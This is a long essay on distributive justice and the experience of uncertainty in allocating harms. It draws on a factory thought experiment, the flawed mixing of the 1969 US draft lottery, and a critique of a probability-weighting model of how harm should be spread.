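# Distributive justice and the experience of uncertainty as grounds for judging how harms are allocated

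## Shares of harm, risks of harm and the feeling of being at risk

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be distributed among people. Much of the writing on it deals with benefits such as income and medical care, but decisions often distribute harms too. A government that raises a speed limit can estimate roughly how many more people will die on the roads, but it knows much less about who they will be. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, describe each such policy as a list of probabilities of harm, one for every member of the population. They point out that people often start arguing over a policy after officials have cut the total harm to a low and more or less fixed level, so the dispute is about who should bear the remaining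 harm or the risk of it.

People judge how harms are allocated on at least two grounds. They may ask whether the harm, or the risk of it, is shared fairly. They may also ask what it is like to live under the arrangement, since a person who does not know whether a harm is coming can worry about it for a long time. Before the United States draft lottery of 1969, for example, an eligible man could go from eighteen to twenty-six without knowing whether the army would call him up. The fairest arrangement is not always the one that causes the least worry, even when the same number of people are hurt under each.

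### One burn among ten workers

Ten workers at a factory must repair a steam line on Friday. The job takes all ten, and whoever holds the valve will burn a hand. Whatever the manager does, exactly one worker will be burned. The workers are equally able to hold the valve, the burn would hurt each of them equally, and none of them has done anything to deserve it.

On Monday the manager considers three ways of choosing who will go to the valve. She could pick one worker, Tom, and keep the choice to herself until Friday morning. She could tell all ten workers on Monday that they will draw lots on Friday morning. Or she could say nothing all week, draw the lots alone on Friday morning, and send the loser to the valve.

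A worker's *prospect* under an option is the set of outcomes the option might bring that worker, with their probabilities. If the manager names Tom, Tom is certain to be burned and the other nine are certain to escape. Under either draw, all ten have the same prospect, a one-in-ten chance of being burned.

*Expected harm* is each person's probability of harm times the size of that harm, summed over everyone. If the burn counts as one unit, naming Tom gives 1 for Tom and 0 for each of the others, totalling 1. Either draw gives each of the ten workers one tenth, also totalling 1. *Realised harm*, the harm that actually happens, is one burned hand on Friday whichever way the manager chooses. A manager who cared only about the total number of burns would have no reason to prefer any of the three methods.

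Expected and realised harm match here only because one burn is certain in the example; usually they differ. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, compares a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people with a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the first looks better, but nobody knows which choice will leave fewer people dead. Across very many decisions, the differences between expected and realised deaths tend to even out. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about a hundred more people will die each year without them, but expected deaths give no such assurance about a single rare event.

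Because the outcome can differ so much from the chances, an allocation needs to be judged at two points in time. Judging it *ex ante* means judging it by the chances each person faces before the uncertainty is resolved. Judging it *ex post* means judging it by the outcome, once it is settled who suffers the harm. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a mathematical study of where to site a shared facility so that nobody bears too great a cost, expresses the difference as the order of two operations, averaging over the possible outcomes and finding the largest cost to any person. The ex ante measure, max E[c], is the largest expected cost that any person faces. The ex post measure, E[max c], is the largest cost that anyone bears in each outcome, averaged over the outcomes.

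The example of the workers shows how much these two measures can differ. If the manager names Tom, the largest expected harm and the expected largest harm are both 1. If she draws lots, the largest expected harm drops to 0.1, because each worker has a one-in-ten chance of being burned. The expected largest harm stays at 1, because one worker's hand will be burned whoever is drawn.

That limit on what a lottery can do is fairly general. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), which studies goods that must be handed out one at a time as they arrive, proves that any degree of fairness a random procedure guarantees in every possible outcome can also be guaranteed without randomness. Giving each good to a recipient at random, with equal chances, is exactly fair ex ante, meaning that nobody can expect to do better with another person's share than with their own. Drawing lots gives the ten workers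 equal chances on Monday but leaves Friday's result as lopsided as before.

A risk is *concentrated* when a few people each face a high probability of harm, and *diffuse* when the same total expected harm is spread over many people at low probability. If the manager names Tom, the risk is as concentrated as it can be. A draw among all ten workers makes it as diffuse as this workforce allows, and a coin toss between Tom and one colleague falls in between.

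### Dividing the harm, dividing the chances, and waiting

Someone judging the manager's choice can start with how the harm itself is divided. A burn cannot be split ten ways, so one person bears all of it under every option, which leaves little to compare between individuals. There is more to compare between social groups. Suppose three of the ten are agency staff on short contracts. A draw among all ten places 0.3 of the expected harm on them, in proportion to their numbers. A draw among only the agency staff would give each of them a one in three chance of being burned, and the expected total would still be one burn. After one repair, the two procedures might look identical, with one burned agency worker either way. After a hundred repairs, the agency staff would have taken about thirty burns under the first procedure and all hundred under the second.

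Hansson worries about this kind of pattern. He imagines a society that protects one class of workers and exposes another to large occupational risks, yet leaves even the lower class slightly better off than it would be outside society. A rule that permits any system of risk-taking that benefits each person would permit that society. Hansson therefore adds the requirement that the system be equitable, so that those who run the risks get a fair share of the gains. The same concern applies to how governments add up lives and money. According to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* that standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out whether costs fall on the rich or the poor, and proposes giving extra weight to changes in well-being for people who have less of it.

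A judge can also ask how the risk is divided, since people can face equal chances of a harm that only one of them suffers. Many people care enough about this division to accept a somewhat worse total. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 0.9 probability of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 probability of death each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, on the ground that doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives a closer case, in which either one person faces a 0.9 probability of death or a hundred people face 0.01 each, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Anyone who only minimises expected deaths must choose to expose the single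 person, and the entry treats reluctance to do so as a common expression of the wish to be fair. It is also disputed whether a person loses anything just by bearing a risk that does not result in harm, as when a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian.

*Felt uncertainty* is the worry, dread or hope of a person who does not know whether a harm will come. If the manager announces the draw on Monday, ten people have four days to think about the valve, whereas none of them will think about it if she says nothing. Heidari and colleagues make the same point about a lottery over a whole population, which treats everyone alike but leaves everyone to worry in the meantime.

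| Manager's choice | Chance of a burn, as of Monday | The workers' week |
|---|---|---|
| Names Tom and keeps quiet | Tom 1, the other nine 0 | No worry |
| Announces a draw | 1/10 each | All ten know and may worry |
| Draws in secret | 1/10 each | No worry |

The secret draw separates the workers' chances of harm from the experience of waiting. When Tom is quietly named, he is certain to be burned and the other nine face no risk. The secret draw gives each of the ten workers a one in ten chance of a burn, but every worker's week is exactly the same under either method. Announcing the draw leaves those chances the same but changes the workers' week.

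If a manager instead announced Tom's name on Monday, the other nine workers would know they were safe. Tom might feel sick with dread, but this would not be felt uncertainty in the strict sense, since he would know what was coming.

### Danger on the evidence and danger as a person senses it

A person's chance of being harmed depends on whose information is used to estimate it. Suppose the manager has secretly picked Tom, and a rumour gets out that she has picked someone. Each of the ten workers, including Tom, would now reasonably put their own chance at one in ten, but the manager knows that Tom's is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The workers would spend the rest of the week much as they would have spent it waiting for an announced draw, although there will be no draw and nine of them are in no danger. Anyone judging how the manager divided the chances has to use her information, because it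 is more complete.

The workers' own sense of danger is a separate matter, and it need not match even the information they have. In the announced draw, one worker may be sure that the manager has rigged the lots against him and another may never think about the valve, though on the evidence each has one chance in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with a grass snake, which has no venom. A person who does not know this is uncertain whether the snake could poison her, and her fear would be real, but she runs no risk of poisoning. The entry also notes that people's appraisals of a danger depend on more than its probability, for example on whether they have any control over it.

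A whole town can be in the position of the person with the snake. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, invents a community of 1,000 adults who all believe that a natural contaminant in their drinking water may be causing cancer. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, some of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at doses far above those in the water. The residents distrust officials and remain frightened. Portney asks readers whether the yearly benefit of removing the contaminant would be a million dollars, nothing, or some figure in between.

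When experts and the public disagree about a risk, the evidence does not always favor the experts. Hansson observes that experts have been wrong before, and that for a lay person the possibility of their being wrong again may be a large part of the danger. So it can be reasonable to distrust a confident estimate. A low official probability does not show whether people's fear is in proportion to the evidence or well above or below it.

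### Whether worry belongs in the total

On one view, felt uncertainty is a harm like any other and should be included in the total. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes that regulators treat fear as they already treat headaches and coughs, by predicting how many days of it a regulation would prevent and multiplying by a standard price per day drawn from interviews about what people would pay. If we apply this to the factory, the three options no longer have equal totals. If all ten workers worry from Monday to Friday, the announced draw results in one burn and forty fear-days, while the quiet naming and the secret draw each result in one burn and no fear-days. The totals were equal earlier only because they counted only burned hands.

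The rival view is that people are owed fairness whether or not anyone feels anything. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) makes a related argument about inequality by imagining a world whose two halves do not know of each other's existence. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200; in the other, everybody has 140. The unequal version has the higher average, and its inequality cannot cause envy or loss of self-respect because nobody knows about it. Anyone who still thinks that version is worse must think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit also accepts that a person may decide that inequality between such unconnected groups is not bad at all.

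Parfit also describes a view on which an unequal result is objectionable because of how it came about. Justice may require a fair lottery for a good that cannot be divided, and the same reasoning extends naturally to a harm such as a burn. People who hold this view can disagree about the lottery's purpose. Suppose one worker's slip sticks to the lid of the box, so he is never in any danger, and nobody notices until afterwards. The draw succeeded if its purpose was only to prevent favouritism, but it unintentionally failed if its purpose was to give each worker an equal chance.

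A person can accept both claims, counting the forty fear-days and also caring how the manager chose, but must then decide how much worry a fair procedure is worth. People who accept only one claim disagree about Tom. Someone who counts only burns and worry thinks naming him quietly is no better or worse than drawing lots in secret. Someone who thinks Tom was owed a fair chance believes the manager wronged him by naming him, even if he would have lost the draw anyway and never finds out how she chose.

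## The United States draft lottery of 1969

In the mid-1960s nearly two million American men reached draft age every year, and the armed forces needed only a third to a half of them. Volunteers filled most of the places and conscripts the rest. President Lyndon Johnson asked the National Advisory Commission on Selective Service, a group of twenty people chaired by the lawyer Burke Marshall, how the government should choose the conscripts. *Who Serves When Not All Serve?* (1967), the commission's report, described a system run by more than 4,000 local boards, whose unpaid members had an average age of 58.

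Every man registered with his local draft board at eighteen, and the board either classed him as available or gave him a deferment or an exemption. When the Defense Department called for men, each board received a quota. It took men who had broken the draft rules, then volunteers, then the rest in order of age, from 25 down to 19. The Marshall Commission found that hardly anyone in cities knew who sat on his board, though supporters of the system saw the boards as groups of neighbours. The boards also applied different rules. For example, a student needed 12 semester hours to count as full-time in some states and 15 in others.

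Draft boards called the oldest men first, so a man's risk of being drafted grew as he aged. He became liable at nineteen and stayed liable until he was drafted or turned twenty-six. Nixon noted in his *Special Message to the Congress on Reforming the Military Draft* (1969) that in years when the army needed few conscripts, their average age at induction was nearly twenty-four, which meant they had waited almost five years.

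### Two grounds and three changes

In a message to Congress on 13 May 1969, President Richard Nixon gave two grounds for reforming the draft. The government had a moral duty to "spread the risk of induction equally among those who are eligible", and the existing rules put the average young man through "a prolonged time of great uncertainty" just when he was deciding about education, work and marriage. Lyndon Johnson had already paired these grounds when he told the Marshall Commission to consider both fairness and minimising uncertainty. Nixon's main proposals were to call the youngest men first, to cut the period of greatest liability from seven years to one, and to choose men by lot. None of these would have reduced the number of men the army took. Heidari and colleagues later tried to explain the appeal of such a change with a formal model.

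Calling the youngest first mainly gave men more certainty, since they would face the draft at nineteen and could make their plans afterwards. It also reduced the harm. The Marshall Commission had argued that two years in the army disrupt a 19-year-old's life less than an older man's, because fewer 19-year-olds have married or learned a trade. Calling the youngest first did not by itself make the draft fairer. If boards had called 19-year-olds from oldest to youngest, men born in January would have gone before men born in December every year.

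The one-year limit's only benefit was greater certainty. A man who was not called during his year moved to a lower-priority group, which boards would draft from only if they ran out of men in the current one. His overall chance of serving did not necessarily change, because the limit could concentrate seven years of risk into one.

Any honest lottery would have given the men in a year's pool equal chances of being drafted, but Nixon's proposal also reduced their uncertainty. He wanted to hold the draw before the year began and let each man keep his place in the order, so that he could judge early how likely he was to go. If officials had instead drawn new names every month, the chances would have been just as equal, but the whole pool would have kept waiting until the end of the year.

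### Birthdays in a glass bowl

Congress had forbidden Johnson to set up a lottery without its approval, but Nixon persuaded it to lift the ban, as Fienberg (1971) recounts in *Randomization and Social Affairs*. The draw took place in Washington on 1 December 1969, in front of television cameras. According to the Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries*, officials drew 366 blue plastic capsules by hand from a large glass container, each holding one date of the year. The first date drawn was 14 September, so every man born on that day between 1944 and 1950 received number 1. A separate draw ranked the letters of the alphabet to settle the order among men who shared a birthday.

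Draft boards called men in the order of their numbers throughout 1970 and got as far as 195. Someone who knew this cutoff before the drawing would have put each man's chance of getting a number that would be called at 195 in 366, or about 53 percent. After the drawing, a fit man without a deferment who held number 5 could be almost certain of being called, and a man who held number 350 could be almost certain of not being called. The Marshall Commission had foreseen that men in the middle of the order might stay in doubt all year. A contributor to Marquette University Law School's *Remembering Conscription in the United States* (2011) recalls that the forecast for 1970 was 215, so men with numbers from 196 to 215 had reason to expect a call but did not get one.

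Whether the lottery shared the risk equally therefore depends on when one judges it. The men's prospects were equal on 30 November but very unequal by 2 December, although the army had not yet drafted anyone under the new order. The draw gave men certainty by making their chances unequal. This certainty was a mixed blessing, because a man with number 5 went from doubt to something closer to dread.

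The chance of being called differed by birth year. The highest number called was 195 for men born in 1950, 125 for men born in 1951 and 95 for men born in 1952, so their chances were about 53, 34 and 26 percent. The government drafted nobody from later lotteries. Nixon had promised equal risk only among men vulnerable in the same year, and a man born on the last day of 1950 was much more likely to be called than one born the next day.

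### The capsules that nobody stirred

Fienberg, a statistician, based his description of the preparations on a newspaper account that the officer in charge confirmed as basically correct. Two officials put the 31 capsules for January into a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty side, scraped them into the January ones, and did the same for each later month. The January capsules were therefore mixed eleven times and the December capsules once. One of the officials shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Shortly before the draw, somebody carried it down and poured the capsules into the bowl. Nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

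In a well-mixed draw, the draft numbers for each month should average about 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reprints the averages Fienberg published: 201.2 for January, 225.8 for March, 148.7 for November and 121.5 for December. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) reports that of the 183 dates in the earlier, more dangerous half of the call order, 109 fell between July and December and 74 between January and June. A fair draw would produce a split that uneven fewer than five times in ten thousand.

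The faulty draw may not have wronged anybody, at least before people knew about the fault. No official favoured any month. The officer who poured the capsules did not know which end of the box he had poured from, and if he had poured from the other end, the December dates might have sunk to the bottom and come out last. So on the evidence anyone had beforehand, a man born in December was about as likely to gain from the bad mixing as to lose by it. The bad mixing made men born in the same month likely to do well or badly as a group, but it did not change the number of men taken or how the men felt on the night.

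John Tukey, the Princeton statistician whom the National Academy of Sciences asked to look into the problem, held that randomness depends on what we know about a process and cannot be judged from a single result. By that standard, the 1969 process was defective regardless of which months it hurt. Officials also had good reason to know better, because in the 1940 draft lottery they had added numbered capsules in batches of about a hundred and stirred them poorly, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. A man born in December could fairly complain that the 1969 draw was careless, but he could never show that a careful one would have given him a higher number.

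His complaint became stronger once the fault was known. A White House aide described it in a memo on 13 December, Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the Academy about it on 18 December, and the *New York Times* reported it on 4 January. Nixon was disturbed and wanted it corrected, but officials changed the procedure only for the next draw, in July 1970, for men born in 1951. They loaded dates into one drum and numbers into another, in orders taken from random tables, and turned the drums for an hour before they started. Men born from 1944 to 1950 kept their numbers. A second draw for them would have been fairer, but it would have taken away the safety of every man who already held a high number and made the whole pool uncertain again.

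### Equal risk among those who are eligible

Nixon's promise covered only eligible men, which left out those with deferments. Kissinger told Nixon in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that 13 million of the 20 million draft-age registrants had deferments. Student deferments were the most disputed, and Nixon chose to keep them for undergraduates because he thought letting a diligent student finish college was a wise national investment.

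The Marshall Commission had split on student deferments. All its members agreed that a deferment should never become an exemption. Under the old rules it often had, because a man could keep deferring service through college, graduate school, and then a protected job or fatherhood until he reached twenty-six. The majority wanted no new student deferments, with a few exceptions. They argued that the chance to go to college still reflected social and economic advantage, and that in wartime a student who could choose when to serve might wait until the fighting ended. They also doubted that a two-year interruption would deter many men from higher education, citing the veterans who had filled colleges after the Second World War. The minority blamed the abuses on bad administration and replied that a student could just as easily defer service into a worse war, as a freshman who took a deferment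 in 1962 had done.

Nixon's version met part of the majority's objection. A student received his number along with everyone else, kept it while he studied, and entered the pool when his deferment ended. Deferment would have been only a delay if the draft had continued at the same rate, but the calls shrank and the last one came in December 1972. The contributor to the Marquette collection, born in 1952, had a student deferment and drew number 81 in a year when boards called men with numbers up to 95. A man born on the same day who had gone straight to work would have been in line for a call.

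Race also affected who reached the pool and who could avoid it. According to Marshall Commission figures for 1964, almost half of nonwhite men in their late twenties were unfit for service by the army's standards, compared with about a quarter of white men. Among those who qualified, the draft had taken 30.2 percent of Black men and 18.8 percent of white men. The Commission traced this gap mainly to the Reserves and the officer programmes, which offered other ways to meet the obligation and admitted few Black men. About a fifth of qualified white men had been in the Reserves, but only about one in twenty qualified nonwhite men had. A fair lottery gives equal chances only to the men left in the pool, so it cannot correct these earlier disparities.

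Survey data show that the 1969 draw had little effect on whether many of the men in it served. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *Supplementary Material For “The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes”*, compared white men whose numbers were called with white men whose numbers were not. Among those born from 1944 to 1949, the two groups were about equally likely to have served, because most of these men had already joined the military or obtained deferments under the old rules. Among those born from 1950 to 1952, having a number called raised the share who served by about 17 percentage points. Even in this younger group, many men whose numbers were called never served, and some whose numbers were not called enlisted anyway.

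### Living with a low number

Since the numbers were unrelated to the men's earlier characteristics, researchers can compare men with low and high numbers almost as they would in an experiment. The bad mixing in 1969 weakens the comparison slightly, though Green and Hyman-Metzger see no sign that it distorts results on political opinion. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a study that interviewed members of the high school class of 1965 before and after the lottery. Men with low numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. They were also more likely to have dropped the party they had supported as teenagers.

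The sample was small, 260 people by Green and Hyman-Metzger's count, and the effect appeared only among those who had been heading for college. This makes sense because a student who went straight from school into a four-year degree would have graduated in 1969 and lost his deferment just as the lottery began. Erikson and Stoker also found that military service did not account for the change, so being at risk of the draft seems to have been enough. However, their comparison is weak evidence about the effects of uncertainty, because the men with the lowest numbers were the most certain of being called, while those who had to keep guessing were in the middle of the order.

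Erikson and Stoker still found traces of the effect in interviews from the 1990s. Green, Davenport and Hanson (*Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, 2018) surveyed men from the 1969 to 1971 lotteries between 2014 and 2016 and found no appreciable difference in their attitudes. Voter records showed none in turnout or party registration either. A low number may have had graver consequences outside politics. Starr cites a 1986 medical study by Hearst, Newman and Hulley that found a higher suicide rate among men with low numbers. More of those men went into the army, so the waiting alone cannot explain the result.

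The draw also affected how men saw one another. Green and Hyman-Metzger describe an experiment by Rubin and Peplau with 58 nineteen-year-olds at the time of the 1971 lottery. Most felt more warmly towards the men who drew bad numbers, but those who believed that the world generally gives people what they deserve preferred the winners and resented the losers.

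## One unit of harm among a hundred people

To explain the appeal of changes like the draft reforms, Heidari and colleagues began with a simple hypothetical case. One unit of harm must fall on one of a hundred people, all equally deserving and equally willing to bear it, and a policymaker decides each person's chance of being harmed.

A decision-maker who must allocate one unit of harm among a hundred people could give it to one man, Bob, and let the other 99 know they are safe. She could also toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, add David so that each of the three faces one chance in three, or hold a lottery among all hundred at 1 percent each. The expected harm is one unit every time. Heidari and colleagues suggest that singling Bob out may seem blatantly unfair, while the lottery leaves all hundred people to worry until the draw. Among the arrangements with no certain victim, the coin toss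 puts the fewest people at risk.

### Justice without social groups

Heidari and colleagues say that our reactions to these options "do not neatly map onto common concerns with distributive justice", meaning concerns about how an allocation affects different social groups, given the existing inequalities between them. We don't know which groups Bob, Chloe and David belong to, so on this account people must be reacting to what it is like to face an uncertain outcome.

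That conclusion depends on a narrow idea of distributive justice. Someone who protests that Bob did nothing to earn the whole burden is objecting to how the policymaker divided it, without appealing to a group or to anyone's worry. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge near the end of their paper that the allocations preferred under their model sometimes agree with principles of distributive justice, particularly when the chances are fairly even, and sometimes conflict with them.

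Experimental evidence also suggests that people think about uncertain allocations in terms of justice. In *Justice Under Uncertainty*, participants with no stake in the outcome divided resources between other people. They split the resources equally when the recipients faced certainty, but under uncertainty they disagreed widely and gave less to recipients who faced more of it. Four theories of justice accounted well for the pattern. This is indirect evidence about a harm like Bob's, because the participants were dividing resources.

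### The weighting curve

Heidari and colleagues base their model on probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It is a common explanation for why people buy lottery tickets that cost more than they are worth on average. Economists describe it with a function w(p), which gives the weight a person puts on an event of probability p. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived one widely used form from axioms about choices between gambles:

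w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1.

If a were 1, w(p) would equal p and people would not distort probabilities. The smaller a is, the more the curve bends. For any a, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 0.37, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and 1 raised to any power is still 1. People overweight probabilities below that point and underweight those above it. The curve is also concave below 1/e, so each further step in probability adds less weight than the one before, and convex above 1/e, so each step adds more. Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, found a similar curve, concave up to about 0.40 and convex beyond.

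The policymaker in the model chooses a hundred probabilities that add up to 1, aiming to make the sum of their weights as low as possible. Without weighting, the sum would be 1 whatever she chose. With a = 0.65, which bends the curve moderately, the four options give different sums.

| Allocation | Each person's chance | Weight of that chance | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
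| Bob or Chloe | 1/2 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Bob, Chloe or David | 1/3 | 0.345 | 1.04 |
| All hundred | 1/100 | 0.067 | 6.73 |

The coin toss has the lowest total and naming Bob has the second lowest, below the draw among three. The total for the lottery open to everyone is more than seven times that of the coin toss.

### Why the risk gathers on two people

If the policymaker starts with the lottery and moves Chloe's whole 1 percent chance to Bob, Chloe's weight falls from 0.067 to 0. Bob's chance doubles to 2 percent, but his weight rises only from 0.067 to 0.088. The expected harm is the same, but the weighted total drops by about 0.046. This happens because the curve is concave at low probabilities, so Bob's second percentage point adds much less weight than his first. The policymaker can repeat the move with any two people whose chances both lie in the concave part.

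In the convex part, the policymaker gains by evening out the chances. Suppose Bob faces a 60 percent chance of harm and Chloe a 40 percent chance. Moving both to 50 percent lowers Bob's weight by 0.069 and raises Chloe's by 0.066, so the total drops slightly.

Theorem 1 in the paper combines the two moves for any curve of this shape. When the weighted total is as low as possible, at most one person has a chance above zero but below the turning point, where the curve changes from concave to convex. Everyone at or above the turning point has the same chance. If an allocation broke either rule, applying one of the moves to two people would lower its total. The number of people at risk therefore stays small however large the population is. With one unit of harm and a turning point of 1/e, at most two people can have chances at or above it, because three would need a total of 1.10.

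With Prelec's function and one unit of harm, a coin toss between two people is the only best allocation for every a below 1 and every population of two or more (Theorem 2). An equal draw among k people has a weighted total of k × w(1/k), which is below 1, the total for naming Bob, only if people underweight a chance of 1/k. They underweight chances above 0.37, such as one half, and overweight smaller ones, such as one third. So a draw between two people has a lower total than naming Bob, while a draw among three or more has a higher one. The proof also rules out unequal arrangements, such as giving two people nearly half the risk each and a third person the small remainder.

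The result depends on the height of the curve. Theorem 2 assumes that b is 1 in the more general version of Prelec's function, exp(−b(−ln p)^a). Heidari and colleagues plot the curve with b = 0.5, which raises the weight of every probability between 0 and 1. At that value, with a still at 0.65, the coin toss scores 1.35 and the policymaker does better to name Bob.

When there is more than one unit of harm, the number of people at risk grows roughly in proportion, so r units are spread over about c × r people. The preprint gives the slope as c = (ab)^(1/(1−a)), but this seems to omit a logarithm, because the line before it sets 1 − ab(ln c)^(a−1) equal to zero, which gives ln c = (ab)^(1/(1−a)). For a = 0.65 and b = 1, the printed formula gives 0.29, so 29 people would bear a hundred units of harm, although nobody in the model can bear more than one. The corrected slope is 1.34, which spreads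 a hundred units over about 134 people, each with a 75 percent chance of harm. Heidari and colleagues left the formula out of the summary they published in 2022, and the theorems do not depend on it.

### The same sum for a benefit

Heidari and colleagues also ask how a policymaker should allocate a benefit to maximize the weighted total. For one unit of benefit and a large enough population, the best choice is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. A hundred people with a 1 percent chance each have a total of 6.73, compared with 0.91 for two people with a 50 percent chance each. Although the model includes no preference for equality, equal chances maximize the total because the model gives small chances more weight than their actual probability, and this lottery creates as many small chances as possible.

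When the benefit is large relative to the population, the best allocation is tiered, with some people certain of the benefit and the rest in a lottery for what remains. With a hundred people and b = 1, at least one person is certain of the benefit once there are 38 units to give. Heidari and colleagues see a similar structure in how some American states hand out hunting permits. These states guarantee permits to hunters who have lost enough past draws and allocate the others at random. In the late 2000s Montana, where hunters could wait decades for some permits, set a few aside for a random draw to attract younger hunters.

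The theorem about benefits implies that if the open lottery gives the highest possible weighted total, it is the best way to hand out one benefit and the worst way to hand out one harm. But someone who thinks that equally deserving people are owed equal chances would favour the open lottery in both cases. The model therefore leaves out the main reason people give for drawing lots.

### Worry, discomfort and time

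Heidari and colleagues suggest that the weight on Bob's chance may represent either Bob's distress at his own uncertainty or the discomfort other people feel at the thought of Bob being harmed. The formal model fits the second reading better, since each member of society scores the whole list of chances. The model can also treat some people's risks as more important than others'. Theorem 1 then still holds with a small change, which is that people with high chances no longer need to have the same chance.

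The two readings explain different parts of the result. Worry could explain why the open lottery scores badly, because the lottery frightens a hundred people. It cannot explain why naming Bob scores 1, since Bob, like Tom at the factory, faces no uncertainty. Discomfort at a known victim could explain Bob's score but not the lottery's, because in the lottery nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

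Prelec's function is also meant to explain how people choose between gambles, not how much they worry. It builds on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who turned probabilities into "decision weights" to explain such choices. A person who chooses as if a 1 percent chance were 7 percent may not suffer seven times as much worry as the risk deserves. Even the pattern of choices may depend on the question. People overweight small probabilities when they say what certain sum a gamble is worth to them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models such distortions as a result of the difficulty of comparing options, and predicts the opposite pattern when people say what chance of a prize is worth a given certain sum. If the curve bent that way, the lottery open to everyone would come out better than naming Bob.

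Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, provides a check that does not rely on the curve. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. Adding up each person's uncertainty about their own fate gives 0 bits for naming Bob, 2 for the coin toss, 2.75 for the draw among three, and 8.1 for the open lottery. A policymaker who wanted only to keep uncertainty low would therefore name Bob. The coin toss creates more uncertainty but still beats naming Bob by 0.09 in the weighted total, entirely because people treat a 50 percent chance as if it were about 45 percent. Entropy is an imperfect measure of felt uncertainty, since a 99 percent chance of harm has the same entropy as a 1 percent chance, and most people would much rather face the 1 percent chance.

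The model also leaves out time. The weighted total of an open lottery is 6.73 whether the policymaker announces it a month ahead, a minute ahead or not at all. Once she draws the name, one person's chance becomes 1 and everyone else's becomes 0, so the total is 1 whichever option she chose. Worry lasts for hours or years, and experiments on people waiting for electric shocks or medical results show it more directly.

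### Bob as an identified victim

Heidari and colleagues cite psychological research on the identifiable victim effect to support the idea that people find Bob's case especially troubling. People tend to care more about an identified victim, a particular person known to be in danger, than about a statistical victim, the unknown person whom a small risk to many will harm. In 1987, for example, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and the public gave her family more than $700,000. The same money could have saved more lives if spent on preventive care for children.

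Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes of the effect. Identified victims are more vivid, they are usually certain to die without help, the decision to help them comes after the accident rather than before it, and they make up a large share of the group at risk. In the first study, 127 people judged pairs of situations that differed in only one of these ways. In one pair, a road safety programme would save 25 lives, either all the people who died each year at one interchange or 25 of the 50,000 killed on the nation's roads. Of the 86 people who rated the two situations separately, 44 rated the interchange higher and 13 rated the national case higher. Of the 41 who compared them directly, 21 favoured the interchange and 3 the national case.

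Certainty had a weaker effect. People who rated situations separately cared more about ten certain deaths than about ten expected ones, by 26 to 6, but people who compared them directly showed almost no such preference. A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, found no effect of certainty. The share of the group at risk again mattered, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Vividness and timing did not have the expected effect in either study.

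These findings do not support the model's ranking. If people care more when harm falls on a larger share of those at risk, they should be most troubled by Bob, who is one out of one, and least troubled by the open lottery, where the victim is one out of a hundred. The model ranks the lottery worst by a wide margin. Jenni and Loewenstein also point to economic studies in which people would pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10 percent chance of death as to avoid a 1 percent chance. On the weighting curve, the larger chance counts for less than three times as much as the smaller one. Part of the gap may arise because a person who is likely to die has less reason to keep money, but the evidence still conflicts with the concave part of the curve, which is why the model rates the open lottery so badly.

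Other experiments disagree about whether people favor identified victims. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people did more for a victim who had already been selected than for one still to be selected, even when they knew nothing about either. If so, a lottery only postpones the discomfort, because the draw produces a known victim. But a 2024 replication of a well-known later study of donations, recorded in *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, found no identifiable victim effect. Whether identified victims deserve priority is a separate moral question, which also arises with vaccines that will kill a few children.

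If the problem with naming Bob is unfairness, a model can include unfairness directly. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) keep the weighted sum but add a penalty when an allocation harms some group much more than the average person. The modeller lists the protected groups in advance, and a group may be a single individual. In the hundred-person case, Bob's weighted harm exceeds the average by 0.99 if the policymaker names him, by 0.45 under the coin toss and by 0.34 in the draw among three. Nobody exceeds the average in the open lottery. The ranking of the four options then depends on how much weight a judge gives to fairness. If a large penalty applies to any excess above 0.4, the draw among three is best. If the penalty applies above 0.3, the open lottery is best, as long as the penalty is more than about 5.8 units of harm.

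### A chance of one in a million

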